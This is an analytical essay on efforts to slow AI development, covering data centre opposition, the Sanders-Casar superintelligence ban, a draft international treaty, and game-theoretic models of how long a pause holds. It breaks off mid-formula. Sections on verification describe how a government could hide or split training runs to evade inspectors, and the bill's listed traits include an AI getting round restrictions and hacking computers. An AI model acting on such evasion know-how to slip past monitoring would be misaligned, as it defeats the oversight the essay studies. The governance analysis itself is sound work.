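Most opponents aren't trying to slow AI. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists their usual complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One resident quoted by Fortune objected that the cost of improving the grid "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers. A Gallup poll found that 70 per cent of Americans oppose data centre construction in their area, according to Ground News' *Study* (2026). But a developer that pays for its own power lines or uses less water may win many of these people over, and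 the project would then go ahead without slowing AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect the local complaints with wider fears about AI. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Much of that law would have to address local concerns, though. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it would have to ensure that data centres don't raise anyone's electricity bill, that communities can reject them, and that builders use union labour and take no federal subsidies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders has an unlikely ally on data centres in Steve Bannon, a Trump supporter who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement.

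### How much computing power is lost?

Data Center Watch measures projects in dollars, but their importance for AI depends on their capacity, which developers measure in gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Converting dollars to gigawatts depends on whether a project's stated value includes the chips. The table uses rough estimates of $40 billion per gigawatt with chips and $12 billion without them.

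| Period | Blocked or delayed | Capacity if the value includes chips | Capacity if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 4 gigawatts | 13 gigawatts |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 3 gigawatts | 11 gigawatts |

Developers worldwide planned to complete 140 data centres in 2026, with a total power demand of 16 gigawatts. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, expected 30 to 50 per cent of these projects to be late or never built (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*), which would leave roughly 8 to 11 gigawatts finished on time. Even that may be too optimistic, because up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so one started that month would open in 2027. Local opposition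 is only part of the reason for the delays, since developers are also short of power and grid equipment.

Most of the projects in the table were delayed, not blocked. Data Center Watch earlier counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects, or 1 to 3 gigawatts. Four quarters at that rate would remove 4 to 12 gigawatts, a large amount compared with the 8 to 11 gigawatts that developers worldwide were likely to finish on time.

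The real loss is smaller, because a developer refused in one county can build in another. Developers often look at several sites for a single data centre, so some of the blocked projects may never have represented extra capacity at all. They can also go abroad. The November chip rule, for example, exempts American companies operating in Malaysia and Brazil. There is no reliable count of how much capacity moves in this way, but a calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that opponents stop a third of the computing power AI companies would otherwise have had, and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate for chip controls. If none of the lost capacity reappears elsewhere, the companies fall behind by

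log 1.5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.15 years,

or just under two months. If they rebuild half of it elsewhere, the delay is about 25 days. And a company short of space can give its customers less computing power and keep its training runs the same size.

The third premise of the inevitability argument holds up well for counties, because when one refuses a project, another place usually takes it. The premise weakens as the refusing area gets larger. Opposition groups are now active in 49 states, and a national moratorium would leave developers with only existing buildings and foreign sites.

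### What the ban would prohibit

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets AI itself, on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The announcement also quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to make them keep those promises.

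The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the bar slightly lower, at matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under either wording, the ban would also cover much of what most writers call AGI.

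The bill would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines this as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

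The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. GPT-4 probably took about twice that many, so the limit is below what the most advanced systems of early 2023 used. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

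Setting up a new department to regulate AI could take a while. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it combined 22 existing agencies. A department that had to recruit AI experts and write rules from scratch would probably need a year or more. The length of the pause would also depend on the president, who would choose the department's head. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules.

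A fixed limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a training run just under the limit can achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. The list of precursor traits would address this problem, because it applies to systems regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

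### The case against the bill

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of the first banned trait. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic might or might not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans automating it. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

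This seems to me a serious fault, even for someone who wants a pause. If today's frontier models already have a banned trait, the pause would achieve little, because the models it was meant to hold back until the rules were ready would be illegal anyway. The new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make some of these models legal. But a model's skill at AI research is mostly skill at programming and mathematics, and it's hard to see how a developer could remove the first without removing the second.

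Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 pause letter and has wanted an AI agency since at least that year, also opposes the bill. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. A one-year pause would delay those benefits, while a permanent ban would give up any that only superintelligence could provide.

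The bill also faces the common objection that Chinese developers would catch up within months if only American companies stopped. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would take cooperation between the two countries, and points to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world, but the American pause would not have to wait for either.

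Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies nevertheless supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it has not become law. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republicans in the next Congress. This would drop the most sweeping parts of the ban but keep its hardest problem, which is deciding how much AI help in building the next model is too much. Every frontier company already uses AI to write code for its next model, and the original bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

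### Anthropic's narrower bill

While Sanders and Casar were promoting a ban, Anthropic was privately circulating a much weaker bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

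Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay on pacing asked for considerably more. The table compares all three proposals.

| | Sanders and Casar's ban | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens by default | Advanced development stops until a new department has rules | Development continues | Development continues, with a wait before each new model helps build the next |
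| When the government can block a model | If it has a banned trait or its developer has no charter | After proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Before release or internal training |
| Who checks models | The new department | Evaluators, without a licence | Government agencies or licensed evaluators |

The main difference is that the ban would stop a company from building an advanced system until the government is satisfied, while Anthropic's draft would let the company carry on until the government has convinced a judge. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how difficult convincing a judge might be. By Sanders's account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The damage was small and the danger Amodei inferred from it was six to twelve months away, so a judge might well have found nothing imminent. A court test could stop a model that was obviously about to cause a disaster,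 but it would do very little to slow AI development in general.

### The White House response

President Trump has resisted the calls for more oversight, which puts him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", Cappelletti reports. Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

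The administration had set out its approach to regulation before the bill appeared. At the start of September, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. Two of Trump's senior officials co-hosted the meeting. Sanders and Casar announced their plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence the day after the meeting ended.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks companies can slow down on their own without protection from antitrust law. He is right about a company acting alone, but the companies were asking for help because they wanted to slow down together. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), so an agreement not backed by law might leave out one of the richest developers.

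### Why majority opinion has not become law

The public is closer to Sanders than to Trump on the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

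These answers don't amount to support for any particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a ban, a tax, resident evaluators or only better rules for schools. People also worry about different things. Cappelletti cites an AP-NORC survey in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Cleaner power would help with that concern but not with concerns about superintelligence.

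Polls like these also don't measure how much people care. A member of Congress has much more to fear from companies that follow a bill closely and can spend heavily to defeat its supporters than from voters who dislike the pace of AI but choose candidates for other reasons.

The American system also makes it much easier to block a law than to pass one. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. In 2013, polls found that around 90 per cent of Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, but a proposal to require them failed in the Senate with 54 votes.

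A county board faces none of these hurdles. A handful of members can refuse a data centre by a simple majority, and they live near the people who object to it. Those residents bear the harms, such as noise and higher bills, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Under a national limit on AI, by contrast, Americans would give up some of the benefits themselves to avoid a danger that many of them consider real but few can see.

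## A proposed treaty and how compliance would be checked

The Sanders and Casar bill calls for international agreements against superintelligence but doesn't specify what they should contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which predates the bill, is a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The MIRI staff who wrote it, including Barnett, accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, but want a text to be available if that changes.

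The treaty would pause the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. It sets no date for resuming, but the suggested conditions include a record of solving AI alignment problems over several years.

The United States and China would run the treaty together through an Executive Council, in which each of the two would have a veto. The council could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the treaty, because they think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

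### Limits on training, chips and research

The treaty sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No restriction |

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than about a twentieth of the computation GPT-4 probably used, which is a tenth of the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit. People could keep using those models, but further training of any of them could use no more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce something dangerous. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes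 such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

Anyone with chips whose combined computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

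The treaty also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips and into training across scattered sites. Each country would set up an agency to explain these rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. Scher and colleagues cite the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts have still not settled whether that law is compatible with free speech. The Supreme Court might have decided the question in 1979, when a magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

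### Does a treaty need to limit both?

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on compute would fail without it. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match GPT-4 within the 10^24 limit after

log 20 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.7 years.

If the largest runs today use 10^27 operations, which is a guess, developers could match them without exceeding the limit after 6.3 years, or after three years if algorithms improve 10-fold a year. A limit on research alone would fail after 4.3 years, because compute growing 5-fold a year would raise effective compute 1,000-fold in that time even if algorithms stopped improving.

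A compute limit would slow research to some extent, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale. But Barnett found that eight high-end chips are often enough for the research, and the treaty leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored. Whether the research ban is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on how long the pause has to last. A low compute limit might be enough for a three-year pause. But if algorithms improve 3-fold each year, each chip could do about 59,000 times as much after ten years, which would make any compute limit ineffective.

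The treaty also leaves a gap by letting people keep running the models they already have. It allows this because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. Since then Claude has come to write most of Anthropic's code and run many of its experiments. If a government signed the same text today, its companies could still run capable automated researchers on thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to read the researchers' work to know whether it was legal. Scher and colleagues warned that once such models existed, a treaty would need more invasive controls on their everyday use.

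### Enforcement

A government that suspected another of a breach would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If inspectors found a breach, the council could call for sanctions or demand that the country give up hardware.

As a last resort, members could take "protective actions" against any country, including one that had never signed. These include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

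These rules would bind small countries much more tightly than the United States and China, the two that matter most. Those two would be the council's first members, and it can act only by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. A country that vetoed an inspection would look as if it were hiding a violation, and the other could respond by leaving the treaty. But neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

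The treaty has no end date. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, provided it first gave up or disabled its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A great power that had decided to race would be unlikely to meet that condition. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. One of their stronger options is for American and Chinese officials to install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips.

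### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It rates the feasibility of dozens of methods. "High" means that no major technical obstacle remains, and "medium" means that some invention is needed but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The table gives the ratings for the main methods and the time needed to design and introduce each one.

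| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Sales and moves that don't match the record | Chips nobody registered | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Missing or swapped chips | Undeclared sites | High | Under 1 year |
| Guarding data centre entrances | Chips going in or out | What the chips are doing | High | Under 2 years |
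| Slow connections between groups of chips | Large runs, by making them impractical | Training that needs little communication | High | Up to 2 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | False reports about a training run | Work nobody declared | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors beside chips | Banned work at any site | Chips without monitors, hidden flaws in the monitors | Medium | 2–5 years |
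| Satellites and spies | Large sites, construction, leaks | Small clusters | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Staff who stay loyal or afraid | High | Under 1 year |

All of these estimates assume that governments worldwide want the system to work as strongly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

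Locating chips is the easier half of the job. Countries would declare their data centres, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register, and cameras would monitor the sites between visits. Inspectors could also monitor the fewer than 20 factories that make new chips. Older chips are harder to track because companies sold millions of them without a central record. In time, chips could report their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart think that would take two to four years, mostly because a government that has a chip might extract its secret identifying key and use it to fake the chip's location.

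Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because training a model and answering users' questions involve the same basic arithmetic. The simplest solution is to look at the code, but a government may regard its AI code as one of its most important secrets. Inspectors could instead repeat samples of the work. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors take one of these copies to a data centre that both countries trust, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether they get the next copy. No such data centre exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart allow up to six years to build one.

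Large training runs also need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, whereas a much smaller group can answer users' questions by itself. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow connections between them. They could check the cables with cameras, without seeing any code.

The treaty's low limit makes both methods less reliable than they sound. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 would take about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 operations, but a group of 128 could do it on its own in three months. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of them to rule out a single banned run. If the limit were 10^27, the data centre couldn't reach it in a year even by using every chip. A low limit gives more warning before anything dangerous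 happens, but it requires far more precise inspection.

Intelligence agencies and people inside secret projects would have to expose undeclared work. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and inspectors could interview researchers about their own work and their colleagues'. This is the only method in the table that could expose forbidden research as well as forbidden training. There are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate from the names on published papers that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, the Soviet Union kept the scale of its bioweapons programme secret for years, even with a much larger workforce.

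### The comparison with missiles

Anthropic and its critics both compare these proposals with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

Each country declared its missiles, launchers and bases, which gave inspectors something definite to count. Inspectors from the other country checked these lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country where the banned missiles had been made. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry one and X-ray some of them, but had no right to enter the factory. Finding a single banned missile would have proved cheating.

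Finding a chip wouldn't prove a violation, because the AI treaty would ban only some uses of chips. The better precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries with nuclear reactors don't divert the fuel to bombs. It monitors more than 700 sites, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It has worked well at declared sites, but it needed intelligence from member governments to find undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

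Anthropic says such systems take decades to build. The United States and the Soviet Union did take decades to build enough trust, but they then set up inspections quickly. The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors in for most of the Cold War, and the treaty negotiations, which began in 1981, broke down for more than a year. After Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections, the Americans set up an inspection agency in January 1988, and the first inspections took place that July. Counting AI chips could begin about as fast, since it needs little more than people, lists and cameras. Checking what the chips are doing would take longer, because much of the equipment does not exist yet.

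The INF Treaty also shows the risk of ending inspections, which stopped in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile starting in the late 2000s, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Can a country hide a training run?

Anthropic also warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that the equipment for them has many other uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* concludes that the history of arms control is "an inadequate model for the future".

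How easy a run is to hide depends mostly on its size. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the treaty's limit, and their judgement of how easy the clusters are to find. The times to reach 10^27 operations, a rough guess at the compute used for frontier models, assume the same cluster speeds. The power figures are scaled from Scher and Thiergart's estimate for 100,000 chips.

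| H100 chips | Power (megawatts) | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1 day | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.13 | 4 months | 320 years | Quite difficult |
| 16 | 0.02 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very difficult |

Anthropic is right that small training runs are hard to detect. A run on a thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse could violate the treaty within two weeks, and there's a fair chance that nobody would notice. But a thousand chips couldn't train a frontier model in any useful time. That would take 100,000 chips, which need as much power as a small city. Satellites can see the transmission lines and cooling equipment, so a run of that size is arguably harder to hide than a missile silo.

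A cheat could get round this by splitting a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run divided among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips. Each centre would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and about 500 data centres around the world already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts. If splitting the run made it 30 per cent slower, the 20 sites could still perform 10^27 operations in five months. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of training to improve, and they advise governments to rely on tracking chips rather than spotting data centres.

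However, spreading the work across more sites creates more chances of discovery. If each site had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, independent of the others, the chance that all 20 would escape notice is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. The cheating government would also need 100,000 unregistered chips. It could easily afford them, at about $3 billion in 2025 prices, but the difficulty would be getting them without leaving a trail. This is a particular problem with China, where smugglers may already have delivered at least that many. Any treaty would have to begin by finding those chips, and Scher and colleagues expect registration of the smallest clusters to run into the second year, well past the treaty's 120-day deadline.

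### What China has said

The Chinese government does not appear to have said publicly whether it would slow AI development, or sign a treaty like this one, if the United States did the same. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, an official of the state planning agency promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI. The official was worried about wasteful investment of the kind that had produced too many electric cars, and the government had published a plan to speed up AI development that same week.

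In September 2026 American intelligence agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China's AI came from self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance a few weeks later. Neither government seems to have announced any agreement to slow down since.

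Chinese academics have been freer to comment. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the timing of Anthropic's IPO, as some American critics had.

China has joined more modest agreements. It signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit, and in 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these limits how capable a model can be, so although they are evidence that Beijing will talk, they hardly indicate what it would give up.

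The treaty would remove one likely Chinese objection, that a freeze on compute would lock in the American advantage. Both countries would face the same limit on training, so the Americans could use their extra chips to run more copies of old models but not to train better ones. Scher and colleagues admit that this gives up the American lead. That concession would make the treaty easier to defend in Beijing but harder to defend in Washington, where supporters of chip controls have spent four years trying to protect the lead.

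### What is left of the fourth premise

The fourth premise of the inevitability argument covers both checking and enforcement, and it is too strong about checking. Two governments that both wanted to limit the largest training runs could start counting chips within months. Within a year or two, they could probably be fairly confident that neither was secretly training a model at today's frontier. They would be much less likely to catch a few researchers looking for a better algorithm.

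The claim about enforcement is stronger. Nobody can force the United States or China to obey, and each would keep to the treaty only as long as it thought racing was more dangerous than waiting. Good inspections help, because a government that can see its rival holding back has less reason to cheat. But inspections can't make a government want to hold back, and Scher and Thiergart assume in their ratings that governments already want to. So the fact that chips are easy to count is no reason to think either country will want a limit.

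Checking compliance is also getting harder. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a job that needs 10,000 chips now will need about 370 in three years. It is unclear how hard a cluster of that size would be to find, but it may be quite difficult. Some of the most useful monitoring equipment would take two to five years to develop, so if governments wait until they are frightened enough to want it, the clusters they need to watch may be too small to detect by the time it is ready.

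## Models of how long a pause would hold

A pause between two countries lasts only while each would rather hold back than race ahead with AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this choice as a game. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose the payoffs for illustration, but they show what the decision depends on.

Each country values survival at 1 unit and control of the most advanced AI at 4 units. A country that races alone takes all the control, and otherwise the two share it equally. Racing takes 0.8 units off a country's total, and holding back takes off 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. If both hold back, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 units. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 units.

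The table also shows what happens if a lone racer is as dangerous as two.

| Risk if only one races | A country's choice | Payoff if rival holds back | Payoff if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hold back | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 20% | Race | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | Hold back | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 40% | Race | 2.2 | 1.0 |

At 20 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 1.0, though both could have had 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40 per cent, each country does best by copying the other, which makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Grace's third game, in which building carried a 50 per cent chance of destruction, was also a stag hunt.

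The change comes at a risk of 34 per cent, where racing alone is worth exactly 2.5. A government that puts the risk of racing alone below that will be tempted to break any promise to hold back, while one that puts it higher needs only to be sure that its rival will hold back too. A government may still be tempted to race alone even if it believes that a race between two countries would be deadly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) therefore warns that the case for joint restraint weakens if leaders discount the risk or think they can control advanced AI.

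Whether a pause holds also depends on how much winning the race is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If control were worth less than 2 units in Gan's first game, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe that would hit every player deters none of them, because the risk appears in all their payoffs and cancels out. Something similar happens in Gan's game if the risk is 40 per cent no matter who races. Holding back together is then worth 1.6 and racing alone 2.2, so racing is again the better choice. Fear of AI gives a government a reason to hold back only if it believes that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

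Real competitors can also watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain joint restraint. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

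Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's models only some time after they are built, a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain.

### Why an agreement needs review dates

Gan combines the game with a simulation of AI development. The simulation starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the leading country covers this span in 18 months. The second country starts six months behind.

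Compute doubles every six months in the simulation, even during a pause, so a country that cheats late has an advantage over one that cheats early. A country that waits two years to cheat has 16 times as much compute as it would have had at the start. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the country's research runs four times as fast. It has the same distance to cover as a country that cheats at the start, because its rival's models have not improved at all.

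| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch the leader | Average time to detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Catch-up time does not fall to a quarter, because at first the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying the leader, and more chips don't speed up copying.

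The last column follows from the payoffs in the first game. A cheat gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time and 1.0 if its rival finds out and resumes racing. A party that keeps the agreement gets 2.5. Cheating is no better on average than keeping the agreement once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that level.

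Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't pay more than that to monitor it. Faster inspections cost more, and at the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 buys inspections that take 18 months on average to detect cheating. These deter cheating only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9. After that, deterrence would require faster inspections, which would cost more than the agreement is worth.

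A treaty with a fixed standard could therefore fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year, which is just soon enough when the treaty begins. If a country starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the country overtook the leader more than a month earlier. At each review date, the parties would have to tighten the standard, improve the monitoring or agree to restart.

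The date is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If the country that discovers the cheating needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. A promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to month 25.5, because cooperation is then safer and worth more. In this model, a freeze on the number of chips would stop the agreement from getting closer to its limit, although better algorithms could push it toward the limit again.

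A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because cheating would bring no benefit on average. But about two attempts in three would still go undetected, which would make a nervous government uneasy.

### How much safer is a joint pause?

In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. The last two figures are close because the simulation assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes, so a leader that pauses and still wins protects everyone from the follower's less careful programme.

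If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race, 94 per cent after a one-year pause by the leader alone, and 79 per cent after a two-year joint pause.

The stronger argument for a joint pause is that it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone, whom the follower would overtake after a year. A two-year joint pause would cut the risk to 7 per cent if the danger ends once the first country finishes. But at the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement would hold for at most 18.9 months.

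### What a month of waiting buys

A pause is useful only if people learn something during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for the value of a month's pause. The formula uses the hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386.

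The value of a month's pause is

m × A − w

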